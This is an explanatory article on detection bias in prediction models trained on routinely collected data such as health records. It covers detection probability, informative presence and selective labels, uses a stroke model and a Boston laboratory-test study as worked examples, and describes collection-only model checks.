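# Checking whether a model's recommended predictors reflect the target or how the data were collected

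## How a record differs from the thing it records

Detection bias distorts data when some groups' events are detected more often than others'. It affects prediction models trained on records kept for some other purpose, such as hospital notes, insurance claims, police logs or wildlife sightings. Such a model compares people who have a given entry in the data with people who do not, and picks out the characteristics, or predictors, that best separate the two groups. If events were recorded unevenly, some of those predictors will reflect who received attention rather than who has the condition.

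### Target, record and detection probability

The target is the real state or event that someone wants to predict, such as having a stroke. The record is the entry in the data that stands for the target, such as a stroke diagnosis code. The collection process links the two and includes everything that determines who is observed, when, by whom, and what the observer writes down. The difference between target and record is easy to overlook in medical data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of methods for data in which only some true cases carry a label, notes that medical records list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient lacks. A missing code can therefore mean that the patient is healthy, or that the patient is sick but never saw a doctor.

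The detection probability, written p, is the chance that a real event ends up in the data. It combines the probabilities of several steps. Suppose 90% of people with a condition see a doctor, the doctor tests 80% of those, and 95% of the positive results become diagnosis codes. Then p is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.68.

Real values of p vary widely. According to Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, about 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension have no diagnosis, which puts p near 0.7. For intimate partner violence, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, cite an estimate of about 0.25. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, rank death from any cause as the outcome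 least open to uneven detection, followed closely by major strokes and heart attacks, then early diabetes, with headache and fatigue the most open. This ranking is their judgement, not a measurement, but it gives a reasonable first idea of how much p can vary.

### The basic rule

Write q(x) for the true risk, meaning the chance that a person with characteristics x has the target, and p(x) for the detection probability among such people. A person can acquire the record in two ways: by having the condition and being among the cases that come to light, or by not having it and receiving the label by mistake. With f(x) as the rate of such mistakes,

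P(record | x) = q(x) × p(x) + [1 − q(x)] × f(x).

If there are no false positives, f(x) is zero and the second term disappears:

P(record | x) = q(x) × p(x).

Shanmugam and Pierson derive the rule this way, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves the same identity. A model trained on records estimates the product, but its users usually want q alone.

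Bekker and Davis show that when p is the same for everyone, the model still ranks people in the right order, although each risk it predicts is the true risk multiplied by p. If p varies with x, the ranking may be wrong.

A constant p is no longer harmless when a predictor is itself a record of past events, such as a known family history of cancer. Sharvit and Mandel (2026) work out this case in *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection*. The group with "no known history" includes people whose relatives had undetected cancers. These people raise the comparison group's risk, so a real effect of family history looks smaller than it is.

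### Two groups with the same risk

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people and the same true risk of 2%. Doctors find 80% of the cases in group A and 40% of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True cases (q = 2%) | 200 | 200 |
| Detection probability p | 80% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 160 | 80 |
| Recorded risk | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The risk ratio is the share of people with the outcome in one group divided by the share in the other. It is 1.6% / 0.8% = 2 in the records but 1 among the true cases. Sharvit and Mandel show more generally that when the true risks are equal, the recorded risk ratio equals the ratio of the two detection probabilities. The odds ratio compares the groups' odds (cases divided by non-cases) instead, and in the records it is (160 / 9,840) / (80 / 9,920) = 2.02. The two measures are close when the condition is rare.

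A model trained on these records minimizes its measured error by assigning a risk of 1.6% to members of group A and 0.8% to members of group B, because those are the frequencies in its data. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, in which the developer sets aside part of the data before training and scores the model on it afterwards. If the developer sets aside half of each group, that half will contain about 80 recorded cases from A and 40 from B. These counts match the model's forecasts, so the model passes the test.

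The standard score for such tests, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that the model scores a randomly drawn case above a randomly drawn non-case, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Group membership alone scores 0.58 against the records but exactly 0.50 against the 400 true cases, which no one in this situation can list. A larger dataset would narrow the margin of error around 0.58 without moving the estimate closer to 0.50.

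Uneven detection can also reverse a ranking. If the true risk in group B were 3%, it would have 300 cases, of which 120 would enter the records, still fewer than A's 160. A screening programme that followed the model would screen the lower-risk group first.

The records alone cannot show this, because the same 160 and 80 would appear if detection were 80% in both groups and group B really had half the risk. Shanmugam and Pierson make the point algebraically, noting that multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged. Their method can still compare groups, but only by assuming that the same symptoms imply the same chance of disease in every group. Some knowledge of p or q has to come from outside the records, as an assumption or as new data.

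The assumption of no false positives is also worth checking, especially for rare conditions. If doctors wrongly diagnose 0.5% of healthy people, each group gains 49 false cases, the counts become 209 and 129, and the risk ratio falls to about 1.6. Misdiagnosing healthy people at the same rate in both groups therefore hides part of the distortion but doesn't remove it.

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that often comes and goes and is easy to miss, resembles the two-group example. Hulstaert, Boehme and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups*, used insurance data on about 42 million people. Recorded prevalence was 65% lower among Hispanic patients than among non-Hispanic White patients, and 46% lower among Asian patients. They then looked only at people with a recent stroke, assuming that doctors monitor the heart rhythm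 of all such patients. The gaps shrank to 24% and 22%. Lower detection in ordinary care would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations because the restriction changes q as well as p. Stroke patients are much older than the general population, and atrial fibrillation is itself a cause of stroke.

### Three routes into a predictor

The collection process can enter a predictor in three ways, and a single predictor may combine them.

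On the detection route, the predictor raises the chance that someone finds the outcome. The American Cancer Society advises men at average risk to discuss prostate cancer screening at 50, and men whose father or brother had the disease before 65 to do so at 45. Family history therefore leads to earlier testing, in addition to any real risk it carries. Sharvit and Mandel also mention that police officers who patrol the districts where they previously discovered crime will discover more of it there. In ecology, *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data* treats distance from a main road as a likely influence on where people report the tree *Eucalyptus apiculata*.

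Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried to separate the two parts for chronic kidney disease, using data on 123,460 people in the UK. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six-month period. In an ordinary model, they also had about 2.0 times the odds of a kidney disease diagnosis. Correcting for unequal testing lowered this to about 1.5 but barely changed the figure for hypertension. Diabetes therefore seems to be a genuine predictor whose weight the records inflate. The size of the correction depends on a model of unseen disease stages. This model assumes, among other things, that the tests are never wrong, and the method performed worst in simulations where that assumption failed.

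A predictor may exist because someone already suspected the outcome. A doctor orders a blood test for heart damage because the patient has chest pain, so the existence of the test is informative whatever its result. This is called informative presence. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which the timing of a laboratory test predicted death better than its result did. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who received anaesthesia. After adjustment for age, diagnosis and procedure, patients with life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results in the preceding year as healthy patients did.

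A doctor's suspicion can also determine which patients are tested, and therefore whose outcomes are known. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass. All the training patients had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. Among such patients, the models reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48 at predicting major cardiac events within 30 days, which is worse than chance.

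The explanation is how patients are selected for catheterisation. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually has the procedure only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood marker, has worried the doctor. Among the patients tested, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease that an ECG does not show. Outside that group, the association disappears or reverses. The two sets of scores are based on different outcomes, which may explain part of the drop, but a simulation that used one outcome throughout reproduced the failure.

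A predictor can reveal where or when the data came from. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* lists practice patterns, instruments, reagents, staff and financial incentives among the factors that shape recorded values at each site. For example, 100 of 1,000 patients at a specialist hospital might have a disease, compared with 10 of 1,000 at a general hospital. A certain file format might appear on 90% of scans at the specialist hospital and 10% at the general hospital, regardless of who is ill. In the pooled data, 9.1% of patients with that format would have the disease, compared with 1.9% of the rest, a risk ratio of nearly 5, even though the ratio within each hospital is 1.

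How much any of this matters depends on the use.

| Route | Forecasting future records at the same sites | Ranking people by true risk | Explaining the condition | Use at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Little harm while testing habits last | Harm | Harm | Harm where testing differs |
| Suspicion | Often helps | Can help for patients already in care; can fail for people nobody has tested | Harm | Harm where ordering habits differ |
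| Source | Often helps | No help within a site; can mislead across sites | Harm | Harm |

Predicting what will be recorded is a legitimate aim. An insurer that budgets for diagnosed cases needs q × p and has no reason to estimate q and p separately. Sisk and colleagues recommend that developers consider using informative presence when the goal is prediction, but warn that such models may not transfer to sites with different measurement habits. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, adds that habits may also change at the original site once clinicians learn which variables the model uses. If a missing test lowers the predicted risk, and doctors respond by ordering the test for everyone, the model's estimates no longer apply.

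### Names, and two neighbouring problems

Researchers use several overlapping names for these distortions, often inconsistently. Ascertainment bias is the broadest. The Catalog of Bias entry *Ascertainment bias* defines it as a distortion from collecting data in a way that makes some members of the target population more or less likely to appear in the final results. This covers both who enters a study and whose outcomes are discovered. Detection bias concerns only the outcome. Núñez and Matthews reserve the term for differences that result from knowing who received which treatment, but it also applies to any groups whose values of p differ. The Health Journalism Glossary entry *Surveillance bias (Detection bias)* treats surveillance bias as another name for detection bias, and gives the example of hospitals that screen more patients for blood clots and so appear to have more of them.

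Informed presence bias is the distortion that informative presence can cause in an estimated association. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* explains that people with more medical visits collect more diagnoses of every kind, so unrelated conditions seem to go together. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* found a much stronger link between asthma and diabetes in young adults' health records than in health surveys. The link was weaker with methods that accounted for differences in medical visits.

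*Informed presence in electronic health record data* (Vader, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the visit as a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Restricting an analysis to recorded visits can create an association between the two variables that influence it. In 271 children with transplanted organs, steroid use was associated with 1.83 times the rate of a viral infection. Reweighting for uneven testing lowered the ratio to 1.37 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 2.57). The drop is in the expected direction, but the interval includes the original estimate.

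Confounding, a separate problem from detection bias, arises when a common cause affects both the predictor and the target. For example, people who carry lighters get more lung cancer because smokers carry lighters. Taking the lighters away would not prevent any cancer, but carrying one is still a good predictor because its association with the disease itself is real. In the worked example, membership of group A has no association with the disease. Removing confounding also does not remove detection bias, as Núñez and Matthews show with a randomised trial in which patients know their treatment. Treatment is assigned at random, so there is no confounding at the start, but it can still change how often patients see a doctor and therefore how many outcomes are recorded.

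Leakage means that the inputs contain part of the answer, either because a field helps to define the outcome or because it would not yet exist when the model is used. For example, a blood-sugar reading that doctors use to diagnose diabetes leaks the diabetes label. In *CardioMeta* (2026), a study of models for diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease, every model improved substantially when such measurements stayed among the inputs. Developers can deal with leakage by dropping the field or moving the cut-off date earlier. Neither step would help with the two groups above, because group membership precedes the diagnosis by years and is not part of its definition. The suspicion route can overlap with leakage, though, because a scan that a doctor orders the day before a diagnosis is almost equivalent to the diagnosis.

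## Tracing how each value came to be recorded

The first check on a recommended predictor is to find out how its values, and those of the outcome, got into the data. It needs no statistics. For the outcome and for each predictor, the reviewer answers five questions:

- Who looks?
- What prompts them to look?
- What can they find?
- What do they enter?
- What does a blank mean?

The reviewer then draws a diagram of what influences what, and marks each predictor with one or more of the detection, suspicion and source routes.

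### Health records as products of care

The questions rest on the view, associated with the informatics researchers George Hripcsak and David Albers, that a health record reflects how a hospital works and writes things down, and only indirectly the state of the patient. *Exploiting time in electronic health record correlations* (Hripcsak, Albers and Perotte, 2011) compared laboratory values with terms in doctors' notes over 22 years and found that entries correlate for different reasons. Low blood potassium tends to come before the word "hypokalemia" because that is what the word means. It also tends to come before prescriptions of spironolactone, a drug that raises potassium, because doctors act on the low value. Potassium then rises after the prescription because the drug works. All three appear in the data as correlations, but only the last is a fact about the body. Some diseases also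 seemed to follow their own effects, probably because doctors record a finding first and the diagnosis that explains it later.

Missing values need particular care because they can mean opposite things. Rusanov and colleagues studied 10,000 anaesthesia patients, of whom 25% had no laboratory result in the preceding year and 54% had no medication order. Healthier patients had fewer results and orders, so a missing value usually indicated better health.

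In a study of pneumonia, missing symptoms in a patient's record sometimes meant that the patient had been severely ill. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, used 18,715 electronic records to recompute an established index that sorts patients into five classes of severity. Class I, supposedly the healthiest, had almost twice the death rate of class II. One reason was that staff spent little time writing down symptoms when someone arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department, so these patients looked healthy in the records.

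### The stroke model

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, applied this kind of reasoning to a model of stroke. They used the electronic records of patients at a large academic hospital's emergency department, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log odds of a stroke diagnosis = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a characteristic, such as an earlier diagnosis, and its coefficient b is the change in the log odds when that characteristic is present and the others stay the same. The six largest predictors were prior stroke, cardiovascular disease, accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis.

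The first two are well-established risk factors. The other four have no obvious connection with the blood supply to the brain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that these four mark people who seek and receive care. Someone who sees a doctor about blocked sinuses, or accepts bowel screening, is also more likely to go to hospital when an arm turns numb, and so to be diagnosed with a stroke.

The argument can be stated in terms of q and p. If strokes are rare and there are no false positives, the coefficient of a yes-or-no predictor is approximately

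b ≈ ln(q₁ / q₀) + ln(p₁ / p₀),

where the subscript 1 stands for people who have the characteristic and 0 for otherwise similar people who don't. The first term is the difference in true risk and the second the difference in detection. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's claim is that for colonoscopy and the other three, most of b comes from the second term. The regression cannot confirm this, since it estimates only the sum.

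### Tracing the outcome

*Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023), a set of talk slides, suggests asking which variable an algorithm is actually predicting and how one would collect the data with unlimited money. For stroke, the ideal might be to scan everyone's brain at regular intervals. The hospital instead has a diagnosis code, which exists only if the patient decided to seek care, a doctor decided to investigate, and someone decided to call the result a stroke. There is evidence that cases are lost at the first two steps.

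HCPLive's *Educate Your Patients on the Common Signs* reports a US survey in which 2,124 people had experienced at least one stroke symptom without a confirmed diagnosis, and 51.4% of them had not sought care for it. Sudden numbness, the most common symptom, has many causes, so these were not all missed strokes. But people with a history of heart disease or high blood pressure were more likely to seek care, so even a well-established risk factor can predict recorded strokes partly because people who have it are more likely to be diagnosed.

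Care-seeking can also change quickly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals saw fewer stroke patients, and some arrived after a considerable delay, according to Medical Xpress (2020). Researchers feared that many people with strokes were staying at home. A model trained on data from those months would have learned from an unusually selective set of cases.

Doctors miss some of the strokes that reach them. KALW (2014) describes a study of nearly 200,000 stroke patients by the neurologist David Newman-Toker and his colleagues. Nearly 13% had visited an emergency department with headache or dizziness in the previous 30 days and left with no diagnosis or a harmless one, such as migraine or an inner ear infection. Newman-Toker says these visits may have been strokes with unusual symptoms or minor attacks that preceded a larger one. Some were presumably just headaches. But the study included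 only people who were eventually diagnosed with a stroke, so it leaves out anyone whose stroke was never recognised. Younger patients were more likely to be missed, which makes age another predictor that affects both q and p.

These losses probably affect mild strokes more than severe ones, which fits Núñez and Matthews's ranking. The case against using colonoscopy as a predictor is therefore stronger if the outcome includes every stroke code than if it includes only strokes that left someone unable to walk or speak.

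### Tracing the predictors

The table applies the five questions to the outcome and all six predictors. The answers describe common practice in US hospitals, and a reviewer would need to confirm them with staff at the hospital concerned.

| Entry | Who looks | What prompts them | What they can find | What they enter | What a blank means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke (outcome) | Emergency doctor, radiologist | Symptoms, and a decision to come in | Most severe strokes, fewer mild ones | Diagnosis code | No stroke, no visit, or a missed stroke |
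| Prior stroke | The same people, earlier | Earlier symptoms, or a scan for another reason | Earlier strokes, including old damage on a scan | Diagnosis code, often copied from old notes | No earlier stroke, or one that was missed or treated elsewhere |
| Cardiovascular disease | Family doctor, cardiologist | Chest pain, breathlessness, a routine check | Heart and artery disease, depending on the test | Diagnosis code, repeated at later visits | No disease, or nobody checked |
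| Accidental injury | Emergency doctor | An accident, and a decision to come in | Injuries the patient reports or the doctor sees | Injury code | No injury, or one treated at home |
| Benign breast lump | Patient, family doctor, radiologist | Screening, or a lump the patient felt | Lumps in people who have an examination | Diagnosis code, once cancer is ruled out | No lump, or no examination |
| Colonoscopy | Bowel specialist | Age-based screening, bleeding, family history | Polyps and cancers of the bowel | Procedure code, whatever the result | Not due, not offered, declined, or done elsewhere |
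| Sinusitis | Family doctor | Facial pain or congestion, and a decision to go | Mostly symptoms, rarely confirmed by a scan | Diagnosis code | No sinusitis, or the patient waited for it to pass |

The colonoscopy row is the clearest example. The code shows only that the procedure took place, not what the specialist saw, and a colonoscopy reveals nothing about the brain. Several rows also include care given elsewhere. A patient with a colonoscopy in this hospital's records uses this hospital, and is likely to return to it if they have a stroke. A patient with the same history at another hospital may have neither the colonoscopy code nor the stroke code in these records.

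The prior-stroke row has a different problem, false positives. A clerk may code a follow-up visit for an old stroke as a new stroke. Only people with a prior stroke can have this error, so when it occurs, prior stroke raises f(x), the rate of mistaken labels, as well as the true risk.

### Drawing the diagram

A causal diagram turns these answers into arrows, each of which means "influences". A simple version for the stroke model is:

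```
use of care       →  injury, breast lump, colonoscopy, sinusitis codes
use of care       →  cardiovascular and prior-stroke codes
use of care       →  stroke code
vascular disease  →  cardiovascular and prior-stroke codes
vascular disease  →  stroke
stroke            →  stroke code
```

The reviewer looks for every chain of arrows that connects a predictor to the stroke code, whether through a shared cause or by direct influence. Colonoscopy is connected to the code through use of care, without passing through stroke itself, and this is called the detection route. The cardiovascular code is connected in the same way but also through vascular disease and stroke, so it is partly a real predictor. A predictor is on the suspicion route if early symptoms of the stroke prompted someone to record it, and on the source route if the hospital or the year influences both the predictor and the stroke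 code.

This version of the diagram has no arrow from use of care to stroke, which assumes that use of care does not directly affect stroke risk. But people who see doctors often may also receive treatment that prevents strokes. If so, colonoscopy patients would have a lower true risk of stroke, and a positive coefficient would understate the effect of detection.

A small calculation shows how an unrelated procedure becomes a predictor. Suppose 10,000 people use a lot of medical care and 10,000 use little, and 1% of each group has a stroke. Doctors find 90% of the strokes among heavy users and 60% among light users. Colonoscopy is unrelated to stroke within each group, but 40% of heavy users have had one, compared with 10% of light users.

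| | Colonoscopy | No colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Light users | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| True strokes | 50 | 150 |
| Recorded strokes | 36 + 6 = 42 | 54 + 54 = 108 |
| Recorded risk | 0.84% | 0.72% |

The recorded risk ratio is 1.17, while the true ratio is 1. The recorded ratio is below the 1.5 ratio between heavy and light users because colonoscopy is an imperfect sign of how much care someone uses. Several imperfect signs together indicate this more accurately. If injury, breast lump and sinusitis codes followed the same 40% and 10% pattern, independently within each group, people with all four codes would have a recorded risk 1.38 times that of people with none. A model can therefore infer how much care someone uses from many codes that each look too weak to matter.

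### Evidence that a predictor is real

The detection explanation is plausible for the last four predictors, but each could also have a real link with stroke. An injury to the neck can tear an artery that supplies the brain. Patients sometimes stop taking blood thinners before a colonoscopy, which can raise the risk of a clot. It therefore helps to consider what the data would look like if the link were real.

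| Predictor | Likely routes | Evidence for a real link with stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Prior stroke | Real, plus detection and miscoding | Already strong; the open question is its size once follow-up visits are separated from new strokes |
| Cardiovascular disease | Real, plus detection | Already strong; the open question is its size among people who seek care equally often |
| Accidental injury | Detection; suspicion if an early stroke caused the fall | A link with head and neck injuries in the following weeks, but not with broken wrists |
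| Benign breast lump | Detection | A link among women who all attend screening regularly, perhaps through hormone treatment |
| Colonoscopy | Detection | A rise in the weeks after the procedure, mainly among people who stopped blood thinners |
| Sinusitis | Detection; suspicion if the "sinus" headache was an early stroke | A stronger link when a scan confirmed the infection than when the doctor relied on symptoms |

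If hormone treatment explains the link, the breast lump would be a real predictor of stroke but not a cause, which is enough for ranking people by risk. A link that appears only in the first few weeks would be real but of little use for predicting strokes five years ahead. If all four predictors lost most of their weight among people with similar access to care and habits of using it, that would favour Mullainathan and Obermeyer's explanation.

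### When nobody looked

Data have selective labels when earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are known. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the outcome is missing for those kept in jail.

Suppose doctors test 100 of 1,000 patients and find a disease in 20. If a developer codes the other 900 as healthy, the calculated risk is 2%, and the model learns partly whom doctors test. Dropping the 900 raises the calculated risk to 20%, and the model learns only about patients whom a doctor already suspected of having the disease, as in the ECG study by Schubert and colleagues. Even if the test is never wrong, the true number of cases could be anything from 20 to 920. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022)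 examines heart attack testing, where the same uncertainty arises.

A common correction gives more weight to tested people who resemble the untested. If doctors test 2% of patients of a certain kind, each tested patient counts as 50. The correction cannot work when doctors test none of them, because there are no results to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. A reviewer tracing the outcome should therefore check for kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

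De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' own decisions to fill in missing labels. Where experts consistently make the same choice, the method treats that choice as the correct label, so patients whom doctors agree not to test count as healthy. This is reasonable if the agreement reflects knowledge, but it produces wrong labels if experts tend to miss the same cases, as Newman-Toker's findings suggest doctors do with younger patients who have dizziness.

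Lakkaraju and colleagues use disagreement between judges instead. Some judges release many more defendants than others, so a lenient judge releases some people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. Researchers can use the outcomes of the lenient judge's defendants to test how well an algorithm would have chosen whom to jail. This requires the judges to have similar caseloads, and it still leaves out anyone whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

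### How tracing fails

Written procedures often omit important details. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues read individual cases and found that patients who died quickly had nearly empty records, a fact no manual would have included. They also found that many of the patients had never had pneumonia. After they required a pneumonia diagnosis code and, for inpatients, a discharge summary, 1,935 cases remained, about a tenth of the original number, and death rates no longer differed significantly from those of the original study.

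The repair may have introduced another problem. Very short admissions did not require a discharge summary, so the new rule removed patients who died soon after arrival, and deaths in the most severe class were slightly lower than in the original study. Hripcsak and colleagues knew what results to expect from the earlier study, and they note that without it they would have found it difficult to tell whether to trust their own. They advise reading the cases at the extremes and those that most affect the result, such as deaths among supposedly low-risk patients. Watching staff enter data and asking what they do when the department is busy also helps.

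Composite predictors combine entries with different histories. A high number of days with laboratory results, for example, might mean heart failure or routine antenatal care. In the data of Rusanov and colleagues, patients in the category for pregnancy and childbirth averaged 6.3 such days in the preceding year, compared with 5.2 for diseases of the circulatory system and 1.8 for diseases of the muscles and bones. The reviewer can trace each component of a composite separately, but this becomes impractical for a score built from hundreds of codes.

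Tracing mostly fails for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise something complex, such as a scan or a patient's whole history. If a model recommends the 212th number in an embedding, nobody can say who looked for it or what a missing value would mean. The reviewer can trace what went into the network, but each number may mix hundreds of inputs, including signs of how much care someone uses. The evidence for such predictors has to come from tests on the data.

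The most common mistake is probably accepting an explanation because it sounds reasonable. Once people know that sinusitis predicts stroke, they can plausibly explain it by inflammation, care-seeking or misdiagnosed headaches. If sinusitis had predicted fewer strokes, they could have said that people who often see doctors get their blood pressure treated. A reviewer can limit this problem by filling in the table before seeing which predictors the model chose or the direction of their effects, and by having a second person who knows the clinic do the same independently. Where their answers differ, the reviewer should write down what each answer implies about the data, such as a link with neck injuries but not with broken wrists, before anyone checks.

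## Testing whether collection patterns alone predict the outcome

Tracing produces possible explanations for why a predictor works, and the next step is to test them on data. A broad first test is a collection-only model, which uses whether, when and where staff made measurements, but not the measured values. If it predicts the outcome well, some of the full model's accuracy may come from the collection process.

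### Building the model

1. Replace every value with facts about its collection. A blood potassium of 3.1 becomes "potassium measured: yes", together with the number of potassium tests in the past year, the hour and weekday of the latest one, the time since the one before, and the ward or clinic that ordered it.
2. Remove anything that still reveals a value. A flag that marks a result as abnormal is a value in another form. So is a follow-up test that the laboratory runs automatically after an abnormal result.
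3. Train a new model on these inputs, using the same patients, outcome and type of algorithm as the full model. Blanking out the values in the finished model is not enough, because that model never learned to make the most of the collection pattern.
4. Train a values-only model, which has the results but no information about when or how often staff obtained them, and a baseline model with only age and sex. Older people have more tests, so a collection-only model can partly be a roundabout measure of age.
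5. Score all the models on the same held-out patients and compare their AUROCs.
6. Repeat with a longer gap between the last input and the outcome, such as 30, 90 and 180 days. Tests that doctors order because they already suspect a disease cluster shortly before the diagnosis. A collection-only score that falls quickly as the gap grows therefore points to the suspicion route, while one that persists suggests lasting differences in health or in use of care.

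The values-only model is the hardest to build because each missing result needs a substitute value. If the developer fills every gap with the average, the model can learn to use that exact number as a sign that nobody did the test. Limiting the comparison to patients who had every test avoids this but leaves an unusually sick group. Filling the gaps with varied estimates based on each patient's other results is a reasonable compromise.

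Diagnosis and procedure codes have no measured value to remove. For the stroke model, a reviewer could instead keep the number and dates of a patient's earlier codes but remove which diagnosis or procedure each one records. This test also suits systems such as Delphi-2M, which forecast disease from coded histories.

Collection patterns for even a single test can be enough to predict the outcome well. When doctors suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they often measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) lists when 1,164 emergency patients had this test.

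| First lactate test | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 71% | 30% |
| After 1 to 3 hours | 20% | 13% |
| After 3 hours or more | 8% | 6% |
| Never | 1% | 51% |

For a yes-or-no predictor,

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of cases who have it − share of non-cases who have it) / 2.

Knowing only whether a patient had the test therefore gives 0.5 + (0.99 − 0.49) / 2 = 0.75. Ranking patients by the four rows of the table raises this to 0.78. A model that Prasad and colleagues built from age, sex and the first set of vital signs also scored 0.78 in these patients. The comparison favors the lactate test because some of the tests took place hours after the vital signs, and a high lactate can itself help a patient meet the definition of sepsis. But it shows how much information a doctor's order can contain, even without the test result.

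### Survival at two Boston hospitals

In the largest study of this kind, *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) tried to predict three-year survival from 272 common laboratory tests. They used the records of all 669,452 patients seen over one year at two large hospitals in Boston.

Their first experiment tested whether having an order for a given test in the record was associated with survival, regardless of the result, after adjusting for age, sex and race. They found an association for 233 of the 272 tests, even under a strict threshold that accounted for the number of comparisons. For 211 of these, patients with an order were more likely to die. Some of the strongest associations were for blood gases, which doctors usually measure in very sick people. For the other 22, patients with an order were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol and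 prostate tests, which are typical of routine check-ups at the two hospitals.

The second experiment compared a test's result with its timing as predictors. For each test, Agniel and colleagues picked one result per patient at random. One model used the value and any "high" or "low" flag, and another used the hour, the weekday and information about any earlier test of the same kind. Both also used age, sex and race, and both could fit curves, so very high and very low values could both indicate danger.

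For patients with two consecutive tests, the result, the timing or both predicted the outcome better than age, sex and race alone for 174 types of test. Timing was a better predictor than the result for 118 of these (68%). The interval between the two tests was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 types with enough data, compared with 56 for the result and 47 for the hour of the test. When there was no earlier test, and so no interval, the result was the best predictor for 106 of 248 types and the hour for 104.

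For example, a normal white blood cell count is usually reassuring, and an abnormal one can indicate infection, inflammation or cancer.

| White-cell count | When staff took it | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
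| Abnormally high | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm because doctors generally see only sick people in the middle of the night. Many of the early-morning tests came from patients already admitted to the hospital. Adjusting for this weakened the association between hour and survival but did not eliminate it.

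Some of the rest may reflect biology. In *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) review how blood pressure, hormones and immune cells vary over 24 hours. They describe a study of about 60,000 patients in which blood pressure at night was more informative about the risk of death than clinic readings, so the hour of a measurement can affect what its value means. But they warn that hospital routines also create daily patterns with little or no connection to biology. A collection-only model cannot separate these patterns from biological ones.

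The outcome in the Boston study was death, which the hospitals identified mainly through a national death register. Matching errors occur, but a death enters the register whether or not a doctor ordered a blood test at 4 am. In the notation used earlier, p is high and nearly constant, so the timing of a test predicts q, the true risk. The collection process contaminates only the predictor. Ranking patients by test timing would therefore put many high-risk patients at the top, but moving a patient's blood test to the afternoon would not improve their chance of survival.

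Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time, so they did not show that timing would predict the outcome better than a patient's full set of results. For 127 of the 210 types of test, the best model used both timing and result.

### Outcomes that depend on testing

Collection can contaminate both sides when the outcome is a diagnosis. Two studies of this kind ran a collection-only comparison on their own models.

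Bernstorff, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, predicted type 2 diabetes up to five years ahead among 74,880 patients of psychiatric services in Denmark. The full model had 1,343 predictors and an AUROC of 0.84. With only the presence or absence of each measurement as input, the AUROC fell to 0.60. They took this as reassurance that the model did not rely heavily on doctors' suspicions of diabetes.

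That conclusion about the predictors is fair. About 85% of the patient contacts came after at least one test of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months, so whether a patient had been tested could not distinguish patients very well. The 0.60 may still underestimate how well collection patterns as a whole predict the outcome, because this version left out the number and timing of tests, and the Boston study found the interval between tests especially informative.

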